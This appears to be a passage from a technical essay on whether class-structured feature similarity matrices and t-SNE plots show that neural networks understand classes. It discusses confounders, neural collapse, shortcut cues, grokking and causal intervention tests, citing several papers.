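This score can be high even if neither network has learned anything. Two nearly identical photographs tend to have similar features in any network, especially in early layers, so both matrices show the same pattern. Input similarity is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the agreement between the matrices. Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two randomised ResNets on 20 CIFAR-10 images and found a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a pretrained ResNet and a fine-tuned version of it.

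Their correction subtracts the part of each matrix that the input similarities can predict. Let *K* be a network's centred similarity matrix and *K*₀ the centred matrix of the raw inputs. The corrected matrix is

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is an ordinary linear regression of one matrix's entries on the other's. The subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix can't have, so Cui and colleagues remove them and rescale the matrix before computing CKA. The score for the randomised pair then fell to 0.43 and the score for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair to 0.72, which reverses their order.

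A larger test compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of randomised networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected score identified all 50 pairs. The plain score identified none when the randomised networks were made by adding noise to the weights, and 28% when they were made by shuffling the weights within each layer. From the fifth block on, neither score identified more than 4%. Networks trained for different tasks may really differ in their later layers, so this need not be a fault. Still, the correction has shown its value mainly in early layers, while figures about class structure usually show late ones.

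The correction can mislead when used to test whether training produced a block pattern. For example, 500 inputs in ten equal classes might have raw cosines of 0.8 within classes and 0.4 between them. The three random layers from the earlier calculation would raise these to 0.87 and 0.71, while a trained network might give 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Contrast before correction | α̂ | Contrast after correction |
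|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Trained network | 0.80 | 1.98 | 0.01 |

The correction rightly removes the untrained network's blocks, which came entirely from the inputs. But it also removes the trained network's blocks, although their contrast is five times as large, because the regression can't separate a strengthened pattern from an inherited one of the same shape. The correction removes less when the blocks in the inputs are fainter. For example, with raw cosines of 0.35 and 0.30 and feature cosines of 0.6 and 0.3, the contrast falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. For claims about the effect of training, it is simpler and safer to report the untrained contrast beside the trained one.

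### Pretrained features as a baseline

Many networks start from features that another network learned. An untrained copy is then the wrong baseline for the new training, because comparing against it would attribute everything the original network learned to a short final stage of training.

*Graph Cut-guided Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Learning Image Embedding and Clustering* makes the right comparison by plotting similarity matrices for both the starting features and the learned ones. The starting features come from the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their descriptions. The encoder stays fixed while a small network on top of it learns new features and cluster assignments without class labels. The plots show CIFAR-10 images, sorted by true label, for the CLIP features and for the new features after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data. The blocks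 become clearer as training goes on.

The starting features were already well organised, however. Elastic net subspace clustering, an older algorithm, recovered the CIFAR-10 classes from the fixed CLIP features with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the new method. Accuracy here means the share of images whose cluster matches their class, under the best pairing of clusters with classes. The gain varied widely between datasets, from about 1 percentage point to 17:

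| Dataset | Best older clustering of CLIP features | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 102 classes | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 59.7% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0% | 77.8% |
| Dogs, 120 breeds | 44.1% | 60.9% |

The choice of clustering algorithm also matters. K-means recovered only 83.5% of CIFAR-10 from the same CLIP features, so a comparison with k-means alone would have made the gain from the new training look like 14.2 points instead of 2.3.

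The CIFAR-10 matrices support the claim that the new training made the features of each class more compact and the classes more distinct, but not that it discovered the classes, since an older algorithm could already find most of them in the starting features. The training seems to have added considerably more for the dog breeds. Crediting the whole system, including CLIP's own training, would also require a comparison with an untrained copy of the CLIP encoder.

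### Training on random labels

In the random-label control, one shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a fresh copy of the network on them, and sorts its features by the shuffled labels. The network can then organise its features around labels unrelated to the images. A label permutation test instead shuffles the labels after training and leaves the features unchanged.

Theory predicts that a sufficiently flexible network will reach full neural collapse even when trained on shuffled labels. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplified model described earlier, in which training can move each feature vector freely, regardless of the image. Shuffling the labels therefore only changes which feature vector belongs to which image. The best solution is still full neural collapse, and the sorted matrix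 would be as clean as one from a network trained on the real labels.

Real networks compute their features from images, so the prediction could fail if a network is too small or training is too short to memorise the labels. Yang and colleagues' experiment, which randomly split every class in two, is a partial test. The features eventually formed a separate cluster for each half, so the features of real networks can form blocks around an arbitrary distinction.

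Those features reflected the images first and the arbitrary labels only later. Structure that appears early in training is therefore more likely to reflect similarities between the images than structure that appears only after long training. Drawing the similarity matrix at several stages of training can show when the structure appears.

Held-out images distinguish memorised structure from learned structure. The features of new images can't depend on labels assigned to them at random, so the expected difference between within-class and between-class similarity is zero. A fully collapsed ten-class network trained on random labels would have centred cosines of 1 within classes and −0.11 between classes on its training images, but no block pattern on new images sorted by their random labels. Sorting the new images by their real classes could still reveal faint blocks, for the same reasons as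 in an untrained network.

If a network trained on random labels produces blocks for its training images as clear as those of the real network, the real network's blocks are evidence only that it fitted its labels, not that images of a class have anything in common. If the random-label blocks are much weaker after the same amount of training, the real labels were easier to fit, which suggests that they follow regularities in the images. That conclusion depends on the training budget, because a longer run or a larger network might memorise the random labels.

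### Training images and held-out images

The last control is to compare the same measurement on training and held-out inputs. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran did this for neural collapse in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained several architectures on five image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, until the networks made no errors on the training images and the loss was close to zero. They then measured *W*/*B*, the spread within classes divided by the spread of the class means.

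On training images, the ratio fell towards zero in many settings but stayed noticeably higher for some networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. On test images, it did not become negligible in any setting. This gap is a strong reason not to use training images in a figure meant to support a claim about new data.

Features can have class structure without fully collapsing. By the approximation given earlier, a *W*/*B* of 1 corresponds to an average within-class cosine of about 0.5, which would produce obvious blocks. The result is therefore consistent with held-out matrices that have clear but softer blocks.

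Hui and colleagues distinguish two kinds of collapse on new data. In strong collapse, every new input lands on the point for its correct class, while in weak collapse it may land on the point for another class. Suppose a ten-class network puts each test image exactly on one of ten equally spaced points but gets 10% of them wrong, with the errors spread evenly. The within-class cosine then averages 0.79 and *W*/*B* is 0.27, even though the images at each point coincide exactly. Measuring the spread around the ten points found by k-means, instead of around the class means, would give 0. Neither kind of collapse occurred in the experiment that measured both.

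Strong collapse is an unrealistic standard for a network with limited data. The definition in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* requires collapse for every size of training set, so even a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as the best possible classifier could.

The two ratios can move in opposite directions. As the number of CIFAR-10 training images increased from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread decreased on test images but increased on training images. The researchers stopped training at a fixed, very low loss, and they expect the training spread to vanish for every sample size if training continued indefinitely. Since training always stops at some point in practice, the network with the cleaner training matrix may have less organised test features.

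For a similarity matrix, it helps to add a third panel with training inputs as rows and held-out inputs as columns, both sorted by class and centred with the training mean. If a network placed all new cats among the training dogs and all new dogs among the training cats, a matrix of held-out inputs alone would still have perfect squares along its diagonal. In the third panel, the bright squares for those two classes would be off the diagonal.

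If the held-out blocks are nearly as strong as the training blocks, one can claim that the grouping extends to new inputs from the same source. If they are weaker but clearly stronger than an untrained network's, the claim holds in part, and the held-out score is the one to report. If only the training blocks are clear, much of their structure probably comes from the network memorising the training examples.

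### Does collapse help on new data?

Researchers disagree about whether collapse on the training data improves generalisation, meaning performance on new inputs. Papyan and colleagues suggested that it does, and observed small gains in test accuracy while collapse developed. Galanti and colleagues proposed a theory in which collapse carries over to new samples and even new classes. Hui and colleagues regard collapse as mainly a result of optimisation, with no clear link to generalisation.

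Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hui and colleagues count test features as collapsed only if their spread vanishes as training continues on a fixed training set, and they say the results of Galanti and colleagues don't meet this standard. But in their own experiment, the spread on test images shrank as the training set grew. One can accept this result and still doubt that collapse causes good performance, since any network that makes fewer errors on new images probably has less scattered features.

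Gao and colleagues offer a reason why test accuracy might improve after training errors reach zero. The margin, which is the smallest lead that the correct class has over any rival among the training images, keeps growing as cross-entropy approaches zero. They prove an upper bound on the test error that falls as the margin grows, so continued training could still help.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. Making every feature vector ten times as long makes the margin ten times as large without changing any predictions, so margin growth alone can't explain better accuracy. The bound also assumes an upper limit on the scores, which can't hold if the margin grows without limit. A margin measured relative to the lengths of the vectors would be more convincing. Even then, lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error.

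Collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Hui and colleagues note that networks trained on each example at most once can perform as well as networks trained for many passes, without collapsing. Conversely, one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training data and predicts at random on all other data. One can also extend any classifier with layers that output 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. This would make the final features form perfectly tight groups on any data without changing any predictions, including the wrong ones.

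In an experiment particularly relevant to similarity matrices, Gao and colleagues fixed the final layer's weights in an equally spaced arrangement and trained the rest of the network. They repeated this with ten random rotations of the arrangement and with ten random reassignments of its directions to the classes, keeping the random seed the same. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy and collapsed, but their test accuracies differed considerably on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

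Nobody could have predicted those differences from a similarity matrix of the training features, because rotating all the vectors leaves every cosine unchanged, and equally spaced classes can swap positions without changing the sorted matrix. At full collapse, the matrices would therefore be identical. The experiment is less informative about why accuracy varied. Gao and colleagues suggest that some arrangements suit the similarities between classes better than others, but changing the final layer also changes the course of training, much as a new random seed would. Comparing this variation with the variation between ordinary seeds would help separate the two explanations.

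Collapse is more clearly harmful when a network has to learn finer distinctions later. Suppose a network learns to separate two groups of five classes and maps every image in a group to the same point. No classifier using those features could then exceed 20% accuracy on the ten original classes. Real features usually don't collapse completely. Yang and colleagues trained a network on merged pairs of classes. Full collapse would have limited accuracy on the original classes to 50%, but a linear classifier on the network's features reached over 93%.

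Hui and colleagues tested whether partial collapse also makes features less useful for other tasks. They trained one network to tell odd digits from even ones and another to tell four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal. They saved copies of each network at different stages and trained each copy further on the individual classes. In both experiments, copies with more collapsed training features ended up with lower test accuracy. Collapse may not be the cause, because the more collapsed copies had presumably also trained for longer. The digit test also used only 100 images. Still, the result agrees with the finding by Kornblith and colleagues that tighter classes were associated with worse performance on new tasks. If a paper claims that its features will be useful for other tasks, very tight blocks are a reason to ask for a direct test on those tasks.

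## Whether grouped features show that the network understands the classes

A network that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them could pass all of these controls. Deciding whether it understands what a cow is requires a testable definition of "understands".

### Testable meanings of understanding

At least three meanings are specific enough to test:

- The network uses the properties that define the class. For cows these include the shape of the head and body.
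- It keeps giving the right answer when incidental cues change, for example when the cow stands on a beach.
- It relates the classes correctly. A cow is more like a horse than like a tractor.

The network's answers are enough to show how changing cues affects it. Finding out which properties it uses usually also requires altering its features and measuring how the output changes. Evidence about how classes are related can come from comparing their features or from seeing which classes the network confuses.

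*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses a similar grading for claims that a robot control model "represents" something. It studies models that turn images and instructions into movements, and starts from linear probes, which are simple predictors trained on a network's fixed features. "Weak decodability" means that a probe can recover a quantity from inputs like those used to train it. "Strong decodability" means that the same probe, without retraining, still works after a change to the inputs that changes the quantity. "Steerability" means that editing the features changes the model's actions as a real change in the input would. A similarity matrix or t-SNE plot of ordinary held-out images provides about as much evidence as weak decodability.

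### The case for reading class structure as understanding

Two photographs of cats can differ in pose, lighting, fur and background, so their pixels may have little in common. To give them similar features, a network has to discard most of those differences and keep something the cats share. If it also does this for cat photographs it wasn't trained on, it has probably found a regularity rather than memorised examples. On this view, clear class structure suggests that the network has learned what the classes are.

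Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, write that neural collapse appears when a network establishes "the right correlation" between its features and its training targets, and they credit it with better generalisation, robustness and interpretability. Tian, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2026), in *Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, make a similar case for maximal coding rate reduction, the objective that gives each class its own subspace. They say the resulting features capture the structure of the original data and are easier to interpret and control.

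The two groups disagree about which structure is desirable. Tian and colleagues consider neural collapse a defect because shrinking a class to a point erases the differences between its members and makes the features less interpretable. They would therefore see a matrix with perfectly uniform squares as a loss of information, while the other group would see it as a success.

The best evidence that grouped features show understanding comes from grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises long after its training accuracy. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the last-layer features of each class during training on tasks such as modular addition. The classes were gradually becoming easier to separate while test accuracy was still near chance. The geometry of the classes therefore contained information about later performance that test accuracy did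 not.

However, the regularity that the cats share may not be what makes them cats. There are many more chances for this error with photographs, where images of one class can share a background such as grass or sand, than with grokking tasks such as addition.

### Blocks that come from a shortcut

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) built a shortcut into a network and measured the features before and after breaking the shortcut. They added a coloured patch to each cat and dog image from CIFAR-10. In 90% of the training images, the patch was red for cats and blue for dogs. They trained a small convolutional network on these images, ran k-means on its activations at four layers, and recorded the sequence of clusters each image passed through.

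Three sequences covered 9,997 of the 10,000 images:

| Images | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Nearly all red |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

The features seem to group by patch rather than by animal. At least 50 of the 52 cats in the first row had blue patches, and their features put them with the dogs. Someone who saw only the columns for cats and dogs would miss this and conclude that the features group by animal.

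Kroeger and Bindschaedler then gave the test images patches of random colours. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Purity, the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster sequence, fell from 0.96 to 0.54; the minimum with two classes is 0.5. The original result was excellent by the usual standards for a figure of class structure, and it held on test images.

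The experiment is limited because it used a small network and a bright patch, which is much easier to detect than most natural cues. An accuracy of 54% also doesn't prove that the features contained no information about the animals, because the network may have encoded some without using it. Purity measures how well clusters match labels, not how tight the clusters are.

Wang and colleagues measured tightness on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the type of image corruption matched the class in all but 5% of the training images. In the first 60 passes through the data, the network was learning to use the corruption type as a shortcut. Accuracy rose quickly on images that followed the pattern, and the measures of neural collapse improved rapidly. Later training reduced the loss on the exceptions to zero, but test accuracy on images that broke the pattern stayed low and the features never collapsed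 fully.

The training images that did not follow the shortcut prevented full collapse. Wang and colleagues argue that if every image had followed it, training would have ended in the same ideal arrangement as on unbiased data. They did not test this, but it fits the simplified theory of neural collapse, which does not model the images. A more reliable shortcut can therefore produce a cleaner block pattern.

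### Breaking the cue in a similarity matrix

A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose that each feature vector has length one and consists of three perpendicular parts. One part points one way for cats and the opposite way for dogs, one does the same for red and blue patches, and one is peculiar to the image. If the animal part contributes *p* to the squared length and the patch part contributes *q*, the cosine between two images is

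$$\pm p \pm q,$$

with a plus for each property that the two images share. Take one network with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, and another with the values reversed:

| Pair of images | Features follow the patch | Features follow the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same animal, same patch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same animal, different patch | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Different animal, same patch | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Different animal, different patch | −0.9 | −0.9 |

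If every cat has a red patch and every dog a blue one, only the top and bottom rows of the table occur. Both networks then produce the same similarity matrix, with 0.9 inside the squares and −0.9 outside. They also produce the same distances, so t-SNE can't distinguish the networks either. This problem is separate from t-SNE's exaggeration of weak clusters, which Bergam and colleagues proved.

The difference between the two networks appears when each animal has each patch equally often. When the matrix is sorted by animal, its average contrast is 2*p*, which is 0.2 for the first network and 1.6 for the second. When it is sorted by patch, the contrast is 2*q*, which is 1.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second. In practice, one can test a network by building a balanced set like this, passing it through the network, and drawing the matrix once sorted by class and once by the suspected cue.

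With natural photographs, this usually means changing the backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that separates the foreground, fills the gap in the background with an image generator, and recombines foregrounds and backgrounds at random. The paper uses these images to train classifiers to ignore backgrounds, but the images could also be used for testing. Editing can leave traces in an image, so a fair comparison would also include cows moved from one meadow to another.

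This test can miss a shortcut when the features are averaged only over the positions that show the animal, which is a common choice. Leaving out the background positions doesn't remove information about the background from the remaining features. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) trained networks that label each part of an image. When the correlation between class and background was 0.95, a few principal components of the foreground features were enough to predict the background.

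The other is to scale all vectors to length one. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for audio classifiers that learn from a few examples, found that background noise mainly affected the length of the feature vectors, while the sound of interest mainly affected their direction. A cosine matrix ignores length, so it would show little of a shortcut based on background noise, even though a classifier that uses unscaled inner products could depend on it. The unscaled matrix is therefore worth drawing as well.

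The same test works for single neurons. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) measures how selectively each neuron responds to a class on test data where cue and class are unrelated. If the cue is also labeled, the same calculation can measure how selectively each neuron responds to the cue.

### Correct computation without visible blocks

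A weak block pattern also does not show that a network has failed to learn a class. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on held-out lists.

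In the last hidden layer, however, the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, split entirely by the easy answer. With only those two components, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy question but fell to chance on the hard one, where it began to recover only with four components. Someone who relied on the plot would have concluded that the network did something much simpler than it did.

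t-SNE did somewhat better, because it depends on neighbours rather than on variance. But when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on several easy questions, the hard answer became difficult to find in t-SNE plots too, while the easy ones formed very clear clusters.

A similarity matrix has the same weakness. If a property contributes *p* = 0.02 to the squared length of each vector, sorting the matrix by that property gives a contrast of only 0.04, which is barely visible even if a linear classifier can easily predict the property from the vectors.

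The imbalance came partly from the order of learning. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap, but the networks still represented the easy answer more strongly. The effect also depends on the architecture and training method. Convolutional networks without shortcut connections between layers represented the colour of objects most strongly, and colour was the easiest property to learn. ResNets, which have such connections, represented shape most strongly in the same task, although shape was the hardest. The simple networks even represented the hard answer slightly more strongly when trained with the Adam algorithm and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

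This also distorts comparisons between networks. In some cases, when two networks had both learned odd-or-even questions, their matrices resembled each other less than either resembled the matrix of a network that had learned only easy questions. The differences between matrices depended more on how strongly each network represented its answers than on which answers it computed.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that networks can perform the same task equally well and still have different similarity matrices. In their simplest example, four ReLU neurons encode a direction on a circle. The directions they respond to most strongly are 90° apart, and all four can be rotated together by any angle φ. A linear readout recovers the encoded direction exactly for every φ.

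The similarities do depend on φ. Take four inputs that point east, north, west and south. Opposite inputs always have a similarity of 0, and neighbouring ones have

$$\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi ,$$

which is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when it is 45°. If east and north form one class and west and south another, the within-class similarity at 45° is 0.5 and the between-class average is 0.25. At 0° both are zero, so the contrast vanishes, although the features contain exactly the same information.

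Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The similarity between two fixed rotations varied with each network's estimated angle φ, and its correlation with the size of φ was 0.76. The reconstruction error did not vary with φ (a correlation of 0.03).

This objection to ordinary class figures is weaker than it may seem. In the circle example, the variation in similarity shrinks from 0.5 with four neurons to about 0.02 with sixteen, provided each neuron still responds to half the circle. Training can increase the variation again by aligning many neurons in the same few directions. The equivalence also depends on the circle's symmetry, whereas classes such as cats and trucks are not rotations of one another. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth argue only against treating every difference between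 similarity matrices as a difference in function.

### Diagonal bands in modular addition

Some tasks call for a structure other than blocks. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 52 and give the remainder after division by 53. The network learns a vector for each number, called its embedding. Salah and Yevick drew the cosines between all 53 embeddings at four points in training:

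| Passes through the data | Heatmap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random | Untrained |
| 300 | Faint bands parallel to the diagonal | Training accuracy reaches its maximum |
| 450 | Clearer bands | Test accuracy begins to rise |
| 1,200 | Regular bands | Test accuracy has reached its maximum |

Numbers arranged on a circle would produce such bands. If number *i* sits at the angle 2π*ki*/53 for some whole number *k*, the cosine between *i* and *j* is

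$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(i-j)}{53}\right).$$

The cosine depends only on the difference *i* − *j*, so it is constant along each line parallel to the diagonal. For *k* = 5, the cosine is 0.83 for a difference of 1, −0.98 for a difference of 5 and 0.97 for a difference of 11, so bright bands recur about every 11 columns. Real embeddings combine several such circles.

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) found the circular arrangement with a different method, which measures how prominent the loops in a cloud of points are. With numbers from 0 to 196, the most prominent loop's score stayed near 0.08 while the network memorised its training examples, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it generalised. When they shuffled 20% or more of the training labels, the network did not generalise within 60,000 training steps, and the loop signal disappeared.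 Results on MNIST were diffuse, so prominent loops are not a general sign of learning.

The bands are good evidence that the network understands the classes, in the sense that it represents the relations between them correctly. On the circle, 52 lies next to 0, as it should in arithmetic with remainders. Salah and Yevick found that a network with frozen random embeddings developed no bands and did not grok. This suggests that the arrangement matters for the task, though the frozen network also had fewer weights to adjust, which could also explain the result.

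The rows of this heatmap are input numbers, not examples sorted by answer, so the lack of blocks is not surprising. Later layers can still group pairs of numbers by their sum, and Chou and colleagues measured this kind of structure. A figure of one layer can therefore miss structure in another.

The clean squares that full neural collapse produces in a similarity matrix are not evidence that the network represents the relations between classes correctly, because cow features are exactly as far from horse features as from tractor features.

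### Groupings that the output ignores

Features can separate the classes without influencing the answer, because later layers may give no weight to the directions that separate them. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 10 for outdoor photographs and −10 for indoor ones, and the second is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the next layer multiplies the first activation by 0 and the second by 1, the answer depends only on the animal. The cosine similarity between the activations for an outdoor cat and an outdoor dog is 0.98, and between those for an outdoor cat and an indoor cat it is −0.98. If the photographs are sorted by location, the similarity matrix will therefore show two clear squares, even though location has no effect on the answer.

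Features can form groups that the network doesn't use, and these groups can come from the inputs. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear classifier could predict the easy answer with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in networks that count objects in images, the features from which a probe could read the count were not always the ones that affected the network's answer. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the features at the objects' positions, but replacing those features with ones from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the features did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

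### Removing and swapping class directions

To test whether a network uses a grouping, one changes the features along the directions that separate the classes and measures the effect on the output:

1. Choose a layer and split the inputs into two halves. Use one half to compute the class means, and keep the other for the test.
2. Find the directions in which the class means differ. For *K* classes there are at most *K* − 1 of them. Put an orthonormal basis for them into the columns of a matrix *V*.
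3. Remove the differences from each test vector *x*. With μ as the average feature vector, compute *x*′ = *x* − *VV*<sup>⊤</sup>(*x* − μ).
4. Run the remaining layers on *x*′ and record how the accuracy changes.
5. To swap two classes instead, add the difference of their means, *m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>, to inputs of class A. Count how many answers change from A to B, and how many change to something else.
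6. Repeat the removal with many sets of random directions of the same number, and the swap with random vectors of the same length.

Step 3 sets every input's value along the removed directions to the average, rather than to zero. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses the average because it removes the differences between inputs without shifting all the vectors away from the range the later stages were fitted to.

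The separate halves in step 1 matter too. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) removed 3 directions out of 4,096 from the features of a medical language model. A probe's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find the directions, but changed by only 0.2 percentage points on separate data.

Comparing with random directions helps avoid mistaking general damage for evidence that the network uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which popularised removal tests for language models, treats a property as used only if removing it hurts performance more than removing the same number of random directions. One random draw is not enough, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that keeping as few as three randomly chosen dimensions could preserve all of a model's performance or far less, depending on the draw. *Improving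 Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also describes adding the removed property back explicitly. If performance does not recover, the removal destroyed something else as well.

A control that removes the same number of random directions can still be too lenient. In a ten-class network near neural collapse, the nine class directions contain almost all of the variance, while nine random directions in a layer of 512 neurons contain about 1.8% of it. A fairer control removes directions with a similar amount of variance. The test is also more informative in an earlier layer than in the last one, because under full collapse the last layer's weights are parallel to the class means, so removing the class directions there is bound to destroy the predictions.

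Lampinen and colleagues carried out the swap on the network that answered the easy and the hard question. They computed the difference between the features expected for a "yes" and a "no" on one question, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed every answer to that question without changing the answers to the other, except when they made very large changes along the direction for the hard question. The hard answers reversed after smaller changes than the easy ones because they accounted for less of the variance. The network was therefore fully using the grouping that the plot did not show.

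Their experiment had no random control, but *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) included one. It removed a single direction linked to a language model's tendency to "derail", one of the response patterns it studies. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses. The random removal changed the wording of most responses but had little effect on how often the model derailed.

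Adding a class direction to a model's features can change its answers for some concepts but not others. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) computed directions from differences between class means, added them to the features of two language models, and asked the models whether neutral objects, such as a piano, belonged to a concept. For "desert" and "ocean", 11 or 12 of 12 answers changed from no to yes, but none changed for "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models. Each concept had a difference between class means, so the existence of that difference did not predict whether adding it would change the answers.

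Similarity matrices and t-SNE plots use only activations, and intervening on single units can also show how much activations alone reveal. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) switched off 2% of the relevant channels in an ImageNet classifier, chosen by their contribution to the output. Accuracy on the class "black widow" fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. When channels were chosen by their activations instead, more of them had to be switched off to eliminate a class.

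A shortcut can also pass these tests. In the network trained on coloured patches, the difference between the class means would mostly be the difference between red and blue. Swapping this difference should change the prediction from "cat" to "dog", and a random vector of the same length should have much less effect. The intervention would correctly show that the network uses the grouping, but finding out what the grouping represents requires repeating the test on images where the patch colour does not match the class.

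### Replies open to a defender

Understanding the classes requires some separation between them in the last hidden layer, because a linear final layer can give the right answers only if flat boundaries separate the classes there. But the network's accuracy already implies this separation, so a figure adds no evidence for it. The classes can also be separated without forming visible blocks in a similarity matrix, as the odd-or-even question shows.

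The link between class geometry and generalisation is a better argument that the network understands the classes. Chou and colleagues also used their measures to explain why a network trained on MNIST misleadingly appeared to generalise late. They traced the delay to an unusual training set-up that had first degraded the features. We can therefore learn more about learning in networks from geometry than from accuracy curves. But this evidence is limited to what the test data cover, since the patch network also did well on new images as long as they had the usual patches.

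More varied data can strengthen the reply. If the blocks in the similarity matrix remain when the background, lighting and camera change, each change rules out one shortcut and supports the claim that the network keeps the right answer when incidental cues change. This evidence is strong in a narrow setting where the plausible cues are known, but weaker in an open-ended collection of photographs, where nobody can list them all.

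Plots can also help expose shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a method that groups images by the parts that influenced the network's decision. Clusters that researchers marked by hand in t-SNE and UMAP plots matched the hidden cues almost perfectly, while most automatic clustering methods did poorly. This is good support for looking at plots, but weaker support for plots of hidden features, because these plots were made from explanations of decisions. The approach also works only if the cue varies within a class. If every cat image has a red patch, the patch can't separate the cats into clusters.

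Finally, a defender can intervene on the features to show that the class directions control the answer. This addresses the objection that the network might not use the grouping, but it doesn't guarantee that the information comes from the right source. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) studied how a model that takes both images and text judges the position of objects. A probe recovered the vertical position from the model's features with 94% accuracy, although the model's answers were close to chance. Adding the matching direction raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. Both tests indicate that the model used the direction, but the paper concludes that the direction amplified a prior expectation that did not come from the image.
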